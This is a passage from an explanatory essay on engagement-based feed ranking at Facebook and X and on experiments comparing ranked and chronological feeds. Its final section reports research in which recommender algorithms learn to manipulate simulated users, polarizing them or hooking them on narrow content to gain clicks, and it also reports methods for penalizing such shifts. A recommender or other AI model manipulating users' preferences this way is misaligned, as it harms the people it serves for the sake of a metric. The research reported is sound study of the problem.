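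These accounts are not controlled evidence. BuzzFeed wanted more traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. A Facebook spokesman also noted that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But publishers and parties in several countries described the same incentive, and Facebook's own researchers believed them.

Facebook's experiments looked more reassuring. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between people with the new ranking and a holdout group. But such experiments can't detect the harm that the staff described, because when a party starts posting more attacks, its followers in the holdout group see more of them too.

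In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the role of "downstream MSI" in the formula for posts about politics and health. This component promoted posts that the algorithm predicted would attract comments and shares as they passed along a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this change reduced false content. When the team proposed applying it more widely, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but his condition, as summarized in an internal memo, was "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

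### The weights behind X's feed

X, formerly Twitter, now publishes much of what Facebook kept internal. PPC Land reports that X released code for its "For You" feed in January 2026. The feed combines posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the network, and X says a model based on Grok, its AI system, predicts how the user will engage with each post. X added the weights in August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes them most fully.

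| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the person who posted it | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the person who posted it | −31.2 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the person who posted it | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The weights in X's code multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it. X added a note to the code a day later to correct the many readers who had concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would hardly affect the score without a large weight.

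If we count comments as replies and reshares as reposts, X's weights give the kitchen photo a score of 0.105 and the parking complaint a score of 0.185. If the viewer also has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting the complaint, its score falls by 0.117 to 0.068, below the kitchen photo's.

X also adjusts the scores to add variety. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and lowers the score of each additional post by the same person more than the last. Another step separates similar posts. X deliberately gives up some predicted engagement through these rules, so it isn't simply maximizing the sum in the table.

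Still, nearly every term in the formula is a prediction of behavior. The "not interested" button is the closest thing to asking users what they want, but most people rarely press such buttons. Facebook once found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's analysis of the code from early December 2026, Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" had grown to 55.72. But the weight of a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty equaled about 79 likes, down from 86.

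### Why companies choose behavior

A company that wants to know whether its users are happy could ask them. Most rely mainly on behavior instead, for understandable reasons.

Users leave a record of their behavior every time they open the app, at almost no cost to the company. Survey answers are much rarer, but *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes them as high in quality. Companies can fill the gaps by predicting what people would have answered, but one platform at the 2024 workshop said its predictions typically correlated with the actual answers at only about 0.2, which means they explained about 4% of the variation.

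Behavior is also easier to compare between the two groups in an A/B test. A minute of viewing is the same unit in both, while survey answers depend heavily on the wording. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and most choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

Revenue is another reason companies optimize for engagement. Advertising provided nearly all of Facebook's $86 billion in revenue in 2020, and a company can sell more ads to people who return often and stay longer. Platforms also have good evidence that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back.

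Measuring satisfaction precisely with surveys takes very large samples. By a common rule of thumb, an A/B test needs about 16/d² people in each group to reliably detect a difference of d standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.01 therefore takes about 160,000 responses per group, and if one user in fifty answers the survey, the company has to send it to 8 million people in each group. Facebook staff wrote in 2020 that measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

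### What happens when the test decides

Many companies launch a change if it raises the chosen metric in an A/B test and doesn't clearly damage anything else. Each launch can look sensible even when the combined effect is bad.

Suppose a company launches 300 changes over several years, each of which raises watch time by 0.1% and lowers satisfaction by 0.001 standard deviations. To detect the loss from a single change, the company would need 16 million survey answers in each group, so every change passes. If the effects accumulate, the changes raise watch time by 35% and lower satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, slightly more than the typical improvement in people's emotional state from a psychological intervention.

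The numbers are invented, and users would like some real changes. But the example shows why "we test everything" is a weak assurance when tests measure one effect well and the other badly. Long-term holdout groups help because they let a company measure the combined effect of all the changes.

Short tests can mislead a company even about engagement, as Facebook's notification experiment showed. Facebook also turned off some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active overall. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's within three months.

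### When a measure becomes a goal

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments rely on them to control the economy. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

For feeds, this can happen without anyone trying to cheat. Ranking selects the posts with the highest predicted engagement, including many whose engagement is high for a bad reason. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that users were less likely to consider a post "good for the world" if it was among the 1–2% with the greatest reach.

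YouTube disputes that this is a general pattern, saying it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories, are more engaging on average than other videos. Cunningham and colleagues also say that engagement and quality don't always conflict, though many participants had found a large conflict, especially for political and health content.

People who post also learn what the formula rewards. After YouTube switched to watch time, some creators shortened their videos so that more viewers would finish them, and others padded them out. Days after X released its weights, Hutchinson (2026) passed them on to social media marketers in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. In November, according to Mick, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. Its code now describes a step that ignores predicted replies to posts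 labeled as fishing for them, though Mick couldn't confirm that the step was active.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why measured goals crowd out unmeasured ones. They considered a worker with several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes the worker try harder at them, but also makes her less willing to spend time on the others. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

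Suppose ten engineers can work on increasing watch time, which their company measures, or on helping people stop watching when they mean to, which it doesn't. Let the value of each task be the square root of the number of engineers working on it. With five on each, the total value is √5 + √5 ≈ 4.5. If bonuses depend on watch time and all ten work on that, the total is √10 ≈ 3.2. Watch time is higher than with an even split, but the team produces about 30% less value.

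The fixed salary works only if the engineers care about users anyway, as many do. A ranking formula has no such motive, so anything it leaves out affects the order only by accident. Another remedy from the same theory is to give the conflicting tasks to different people. Facebook did this when it set up an integrity team to improve content quality, but the team's proposals still had to avoid a material loss of MSI.

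### Goals for time and daily users

In February 2026, Zuckerberg defended Meta's goals before a Los Angeles jury, in a case brought by a young woman who said Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, produced a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12% in 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations*. Quartz reports that Lanier also pointed to internal "milestones" for raising average daily use above 40 minutes per user.

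Zuckerberg replied that Meta no longer had goals for time spent. In a deposition that a New Mexico jury watched in March, he agreed that time had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said the company had focused on other metrics since about 2017. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) reports that he also conceded that he had set early goals to increase the time teenagers spent.

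The date he gave fits Facebook's shift to MSI, which did reduce time spent. But setting a team goal is only one of the four ways to maximize a metric. In January 2026, a month before he testified, Meta's engineers wrote about moving Reels, the company's short videos, "beyond metrics such as likes and watch time," so watch time had evidently stayed in the ranking system long after 2017.

Zuckerberg also described a "basic assumption" behind the company's approach, that "if something is valuable, people will use it more." Education Week's *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids’ Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026) reports that Lanier asked him whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg answered, adding that he didn't think it applied.

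Lanier's question is about the weak point in the argument. People often do use something more when it is more valuable, but a company that judges its products by usage needs the reverse to be true, that whatever people use more is more valuable.

AI companies have usage goals too. In October 2025, OpenAI executives declared a "code orange," according to a *New York Times* report that Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* summarizes. They warned that ChatGPT faced intense competition and that its safer version wasn't connecting with users, and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by year-end. OpenAI had recently made ChatGPT less sycophantic and started nudging people who had been chatting for a very long time.

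A goal for daily users is better than a goal for minutes of use. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT to maximize use, since a company can attract users with faster or more accurate answers. But it gives staff a reason to hesitate over any safety measure that makes people less likely to return.

### Companies that correct themselves

Companies notice when their metrics are misleading, and sometimes fix the problem. In its January 2026 account of Reels, Meta reported that it had been asking randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5. Based on their ratings, Meta's old rules for identifying people's interests had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that more than half of the videos the rules counted as matches were not matches according to viewers.

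Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers, using the main ranking model's predictions of behavior as inputs. Precision rose to 63.2%, and recall, the share of true matches that the system found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. The ranking formula now gives videos a modest boost if the model predicts a good match and demotes them if it predicts a poor one. In an A/B test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

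This is real progress, and it undermines the idea that companies must choose between engagement and what users say they want. But the survey measures only whether a video matches someone's interests, and a video can do that at one in the morning, when the person might rather be asleep. Meta also judged the model partly by whether it increased engagement and retention (the share of users who come back), and it increased both. The result doesn't show what Meta would do with a change that users preferred but made them visit less.

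The 2024 workshop found other signs of self-correction. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts. Most gave substantial weight to measures of quality, even though this somewhat reduced short-term engagement, and participants generally believed that weighting quality kept more users in the long run. When Facebook used the small "X" on each post to predict what people would dislike, the share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%.

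Giving users controls has done less, mainly because few people use them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. Meta's choice of default therefore mattered far more than offering the control.

Retention is a better guide than clicks, and it gives companies a selfish reason to remove content that drives people away. It works less well for people who return out of habit or because their friends are there. Some companies accept lower engagement to satisfy advertisers and regulators or for ethical reasons. In 2021, for example, Facebook stopped boosting political posts for being likely to draw comments or shares, after surveys and public criticism had led it to reduce political content.

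## What experiments show about engagement-ranked feeds

Companies constantly test how their ranking formulas affect engagement, but they publish much less about whether users want the posts ranked highest. Outside researchers have studied this most closely on Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Its users could choose between an algorithmically ranked feed and a chronological feed of the newest posts from accounts they followed.

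### Two feeds for the same person

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the two feeds for 806 American users in February 2023. The researchers preregistered the study, filing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data so they couldn't pick whichever results looked best afterward.

Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while copying the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked one side and how it made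 them feel about each side. Some people took part up to four times, which gave Milli and colleagues 1,730 pairs of feeds.

The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

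The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds differ between participants. An increase of 0.47 standard deviations would move a typical feed from the median to about the 68th percentile for anger.

The tweets the algorithm chose were also more hostile toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17). The researchers counted nonpolitical tweets as not hostile, so the 0.24 figure reflects both how many political tweets the algorithm chose and how hostile they were.

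The tweets the algorithm selected made readers feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had hypothesized that readers would feel happier and less angry, since companies choose algorithms that bring people back.

Participants said they wanted the algorithm's selection slightly more than the tweets they would have seen without it, but they said they wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed.

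The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may also slightly underestimate the main differences between the feeds, because an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. The tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's feed.

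However, nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the feed showed fewer tweets from that side. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore reinforce their existing views. By contrast, the earlier audit of Facebook found that users' stated preferences were less racially biased than the feed. People may favor their own political side even when they stop to reflect.

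When the researchers changed the formula slightly to break ties in favor of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. Ties were common because each tweet could get only one of three scores.

This part of the study was exploratory, and the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. A platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. The test also can't show how long people would have stayed on such a feed, or whether they would have come back.

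### Which accounts gain

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure how much ranking increased politicians' reach between April and August 2020. An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the share of users who saw a set of tweets.

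In six of the seven countries studied, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. In Canada, the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that algorithms favor extreme parties.

Individual politicians' gains were not significantly related to their party. This result and the one for whole parties can both hold, because a party's total audience also depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and on a chronological feed each party's two politicians reach the same 10 people. Ranking then doubles every politician's audience to 20. If one party's politicians reach the same 20 people, its audience doubles, while if the other party's politicians reach two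 separate groups of 20, its audience quadruples to 40.

Huszár and colleagues, several of whom worked at Twitter, think their figures probably understate the effect of ranking, because people with chronological feeds still saw tweets that their friends had found through ranked feeds.

In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) used data from Milli and colleagues' audit to investigate why the right gained. Right-leaning accounts were again more visible in the ranked feed. This advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Elon Musk, who by then owned Twitter, had replied to it or retweeted it. The algorithm may therefore have amplified a style of posting more than a political position. This is only a correlation, though, and Musk's attention can't explain the advantage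 that Huszár and colleagues found before he bought the company.

Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 participants and the ranked feeds of 179. Milli and colleagues cite a report, published the week their audit began, that Twitter had built a special system to show people his tweets first. If the report is correct, some of what the audit measured came from a company decision rather than from predictions about what users would do.

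### Switching the algorithm off, and on

Around the 2020 American election, Meta let academics change what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed and left the rest with the usual one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

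On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, it also showed them fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. The researchers found no significant effect on polarization or political attitudes. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that in a related experiment, removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds left people knowing less about the news but did not significantly change their attitudes either.

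These experiments tested what happens when people stop using a ranked feed, since nearly all the participants had used one for years. Many people nonetheless took the results as evidence that algorithms have little political influence. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the effects of both starting and stopping. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American X users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random. Before the study, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one.

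Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on political opinions, as in the Meta study. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they were toward the other party.

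Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed contained more conservative posts, more posts by political activists and less than half as many posts from news organizations. It also led people to follow new accounts. Of those who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Someone who later returns to a chronological feed will still see posts from those accounts, so turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its earlier influence.

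This explanation is plausible, but the people who switched to the ranked feed differed from those who switched away from it. The first group had deliberately chosen a chronological feed, and they may have reacted differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but not for traits they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control.

### Why attitudes often stay the same

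A new feed may not change people's opinions because they still follow the same accounts, or because the change in what they see can be small. On Facebook, according to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, political posts made up 13.5% of what people saw, and the chronological feed increased this by 15.2%, or about two extra political posts in every hundred. Several changes may also have offset one another, as when people saw less incivility but more untrustworthy news.

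The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can shift within weeks, while party loyalty may take much longer to change.

Like Facebook's own holdout tests, these experiments also miss any effect of ranking on what politicians and publishers post, because both groups see it.

### Moving one kind of post

Researchers can move only the posts they suspect of causing harm instead of replacing the whole ranking. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's help. Their browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which flagged posts expressing hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three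 days of normal use, the extension moved such posts down for some participants and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the less hostile feed, but this effect was gone by the final survey. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any change to X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

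The experiment removed about 91% of the flagged posts from people's view, a much more focused change than switching to a chronological feed. This may be why it affected feelings about the other party when the Meta experiments didn't. But it ran for only a week and doesn't show how long the warmer feelings would last.

Engagement did not change significantly, but this is only limited evidence that a company could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. People with the less hostile feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, it is large enough to matter to a company.

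*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) has since tested a similar approach in a larger experiment. It held a competition for ranking algorithms that might benefit users and society, then randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to one of five algorithms or the platform's usual ranking, over six months around the 2024 election. Its subtitle describes the result as reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement."

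### What less time on a chronological feed shows

In the 2020 experiments, people with the usual ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average American user, and those with a chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore reduced their time by about a fifth (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). Some of that time went to competitors. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that people with the chronological feed spent about 2.2 more hours on TikTok and 5.6 more on YouTube during the study.

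Defenders of ranking can argue that people left because the chronological feed was worse, and this has some merit. A chronological feed has no protection against accounts that post all day, and an expert in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* argues that it isn't a reasonable alternative to ranking. Participants in the Twitter audit also slightly preferred the ranked selection overall.

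But time alone can't show how much of the difference was due to quality, because "moreish" posts lengthen sessions too. Gauthier and colleagues' results show that people's settings and their use can favor different feeds. The people who began on X's chronological feed had turned down the default, which is a fairly deliberate choice. Yet 82% of those who moved to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. Switching feeds in either direction had no significant effect on well-being, so that measure doesn't settle which feed was better for them.

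### Do algorithms only reflect users' tastes?

Ranking systems learn from what people do, so a feed full of angry politics may reflect what its users like. People worried about algorithms have sometimes overlooked this possibility. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, according to studies done after researchers had suspected YouTube of leading them there. Ranking can also follow people's existing loyalties. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's recommender gave about 22% amplification to tweets from far-left accounts among far-left users who already followed them.

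Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one partly controls for users' tastes, because both feeds depend on whom the user follows. The tweets the algorithm selected were still angrier than those in the chronological feed. Taste could still explain the difference, since someone might follow a journalist mainly for her angriest posts. Asking users about each tweet tests this explanation, and for political tweets their answers count against it.

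The feed built from people's answers contained about as many attacks on their opponents as Twitter's feed did. If people had given respectable answers instead of honest ones, they would presumably have rejected those attacks too.

A ranking system can also turn a slightly higher chance of replying to some posts into a feed dominated by them. Suppose a woman follows accounts that post 20 angry tweets and 80 calm ones a day, and she has a 3% chance of replying to each angry tweet and a 2% chance of replying to each calm one. If she read them all, she would reply to 0.6 angry tweets and 1.6 calm ones on average, so almost three-quarters of her replies would go to calm tweets. But a feed that ranks only by her chance of replying puts all 20 angry tweets first. The top of her feed is then much angrier than her replies, even though the feed's predictions are correct. Real feeds also rank by other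 actions and have rules for variety, which weaken this effect.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that replies play this role on X. They asked 715 American users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and used a language model to detect those values in posts. They compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

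People's values matched the posts from accounts they followed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, but their correlation with the values that ranking amplified was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though another study found it slightly positive for Republicans. People's likes and reposts generally fit their values. Their replies fit much less well, and Democrats' replies ran slightly against their values, perhaps because they were arguing with what they read. Twitter's published code from 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as much as a predicted like.

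On this account, the algorithm reflects users but gives the most weight to behavior that reflects their values poorly. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this directly, and replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded. Changing the weight on replies for a random group of users would be a much better test, and X could easily run that experiment.

Twitter's ranking algorithm showed people more angry political posts than their choice of accounts or their stated wishes would explain. Users still liked the ranked feed slightly more than a chronological one, and their tastes probably explain much of the rest of it, so the evidence supports a narrower claim than critics often make. The comparison with a chronological feed may understate amplification, because Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm influences whom people follow, and those follows then count as the user's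 own taste.

Most of these studies did not ask people which posts they wanted, so few can show whether engagement and stated preference diverged.

| Study | Platform | Comparison | Sample | Outcome | Did engagement and stated preference diverge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Twitter, 2020 | Ranked and chronological feeds | Nearly 2 million accounts in the chronological group | The main right-wing party gained more reach in 6 of 7 countries | No direct test |
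| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Usual ranking and chronological feed | About 23,000 and 21,000 users | Less time on the chronological feed; no significant change in attitudes | No direct test |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Ranked, chronological and stated-preference feeds | 806 users | Ranked tweets were angrier and more hostile | Yes for political tweets; slight agreement overall |
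| Efstratiou and colleagues | Twitter, 2023 | Visibility of accounts in ranked and chronological feeds | Data from the same 806 users | The right's advantage disappeared after adjustment for posting style, verification and Musk's attention | No direct test |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Switching ranking on or off | 4,965 users | Opinions moved right when ranking was switched on, but not back when it was switched off | Partly: people who had chosen the chronological feed used X more on the ranked one |
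| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Fewer or more hostile political posts | 1,256 users | Feelings toward the other party changed by 2 to 2.5 degrees out of 100 | No direct test; engagement did not change significantly |
| Epstein and colleagues | X, 2024 | Users' values and the values that ranking amplified | 715 users | Amplified values ran slightly against users' own | Partly: likes and reposts fit stated values, but replies fit them less well |
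| *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings and the usual one | 9,386 users | Less polarization without a sacrifice in engagement | No direct test |

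## How a system can change the choices it learns from

Any system that learns from behavior can create a feedback loop like the one between X's ranked feed and the accounts its users follow. The system shows people something, which may change what they want, and then uses their reactions to decide what to show them next.

### How firm preferences are

The loop would matter less if people arrived with settled preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether they do. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for the last two digits of their social security number in dollars. The students then gave the most they would pay for each product, and their answers could lead to a real purchase. On average, students with digits in the lowest fifth would pay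 $16 for the keyboard, while those in the highest fifth would pay $56.

The students' answers were still orderly. Nearly all of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and a highly rated wine more than a lower-rated one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people often start with only a range of acceptable prices, and that their first decision can be arbitrary, but they remember it and keep later decisions consistent with it. A shopper who always did this could satisfy the axioms of revealed preference even if a random number had set her first price.

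Trying the product first didn't remove the effect. In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant 30-second sound. The researchers asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do so for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, the first group asked for an average of 40 cents to hear similar sounds, and the second asked for 60. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes can't tell whether an experience is good or bad even after sampling it.

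Maniadis, Tufano and List questioned these findings in *One Swallow Doesn't Make Summer*, with new evidence that some anchoring results are not robust. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the new results were entirely consistent with the original ones. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) write in *Constructing Stable Preferences* that most researchers take a middle position, in which people construct their preferences when they are new to something. A regular at a coffee shop probably knows what she likes, but someone in her first week on a video app may not.

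Defaults can also produce behavior that looks like a preference. Far more of Meta's users left like counts hidden when that was the default than chose to hide them when it wasn't. Some people may not have bothered to change the setting, and others may have had no opinion about it. In either case, a system trained on the log would treat Meta's choice of default as the users' preference.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that choosing something can make people value it more and the rejected options less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

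### When changing the user pays

A system may change people's tastes by accident, but it can also have an incentive to change them. Suppose a woman clicks on varied content with a probability of 0.5. She clicks on narrow content, such as videos about one celebrity feud, with a probability of only 0.2. But once she has seen three of these videos, she gets hooked, and the probability rises to 0.9. Over 20 items, the expected clicks are

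leaving her tastes alone: 20 × 0.5 = 10

changing them: 3 × 0.2 + 17 × 0.9 = 15.9

An algorithm that maximizes only the next click never shows her the first feud video, because a 0.2 chance of a click is lower than 0.5. An algorithm that maximizes clicks over all 20 items does show it, because the 17 good results that follow outweigh the first three poor ones. Changing her tastes produces more clicks overall if the algorithm counts clicks over at least six items.

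The second algorithm can come to manipulate her without anyone programming it to, just by trying different sequences and learning which ones get the most clicks. It would win an A/B test by 59%. By then she really would love celebrity feuds, and the log would reflect that.

Looking only one step ahead doesn't prevent all harmful influence. If her probability of clicking on the first feud videos had been 0.55, the short-sighted algorithm would have shown them too, and hooked her without any incentive to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives clickbait as an example of a problem that short horizons make worse. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less, and an algorithm can account for that loss of trust only if it looks further ahead.

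### Algorithms that find the incentive

It is also hard to ensure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a simple game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. An algorithm that maximizes only its current score should never cooperate, and ordinary ones almost never did. The researchers then trained several copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Many of the copies now learned to cooperate, partly because those that had happened to cooperate earlier had higher scores when the researchers compared them.

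On a simulated news site, the same selection method made the algorithm better at predicting clicks, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving the copies between environments so that none benefited from its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not on the news site.

A company might make the same mistake without this training method. If it tests several ranking formulas and keeps the one with the best retention after six months, it is selecting for long-run effects, including any that come from changing users. This could happen even if every formula predicts only the next click.

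In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) showed what such a strategy might look like. They define a recommender as exploiting "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make had they not affected users' preferences. Their algorithm recommended 30 political posts to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side.

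The algorithm learned to first find out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly posts from the opposing side, which polarized the user, and in the second half of the session it showed posts from the user's own side. It couldn't polarize centrists, so it showed them what they already liked.

A much cruder method got about as many clicks. It picked posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their algorithm kept settling on the polarizing strategy anyway. But the result also suggests that, in this case, a designer could have ruled out that strategy without losing many clicks.

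The researchers programmed the users in both the news site and the political simulation to change in response to what they saw. The results show that ordinary algorithms can discover and use such an effect if it exists, but they don't show how large the effect is in real people.

### Predicting and penalizing the change

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that before launching a new recommender, companies estimate how it would change users. The researchers train a model on past logs to infer users' preferences and how those preferences change, then use it to simulate users' reactions to the new system.

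The company also needs a way to tell which changes are a problem. Carroll and colleagues judge the items each user picks by three sets of tastes: those she has at the time, those she started with, and those she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They use the third set as a rough stand-in for how her tastes would have changed naturally. The table gives the average total value of the items that simulated users picked.

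| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks many steps ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks many steps ahead and maximizes all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. Training on all three scores fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, though few companies would consider a loss of that size small.

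The method worked almost as well when the researchers trained the recommender on their model of users instead of on the simulated users, so a company wouldn't have to experiment on real people with an unsafe recommender. But the researchers deliberately built a simulation that rewards manipulation, and real preferences are probably harder to infer. The method also assumes a rule connecting preferences to choices, which no one can fully confirm from the log. And it may penalize good changes in preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone becomes interested in politics on her own, a recommender tied to an old model of her tastes will serve her badly.

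### The person before and the person after

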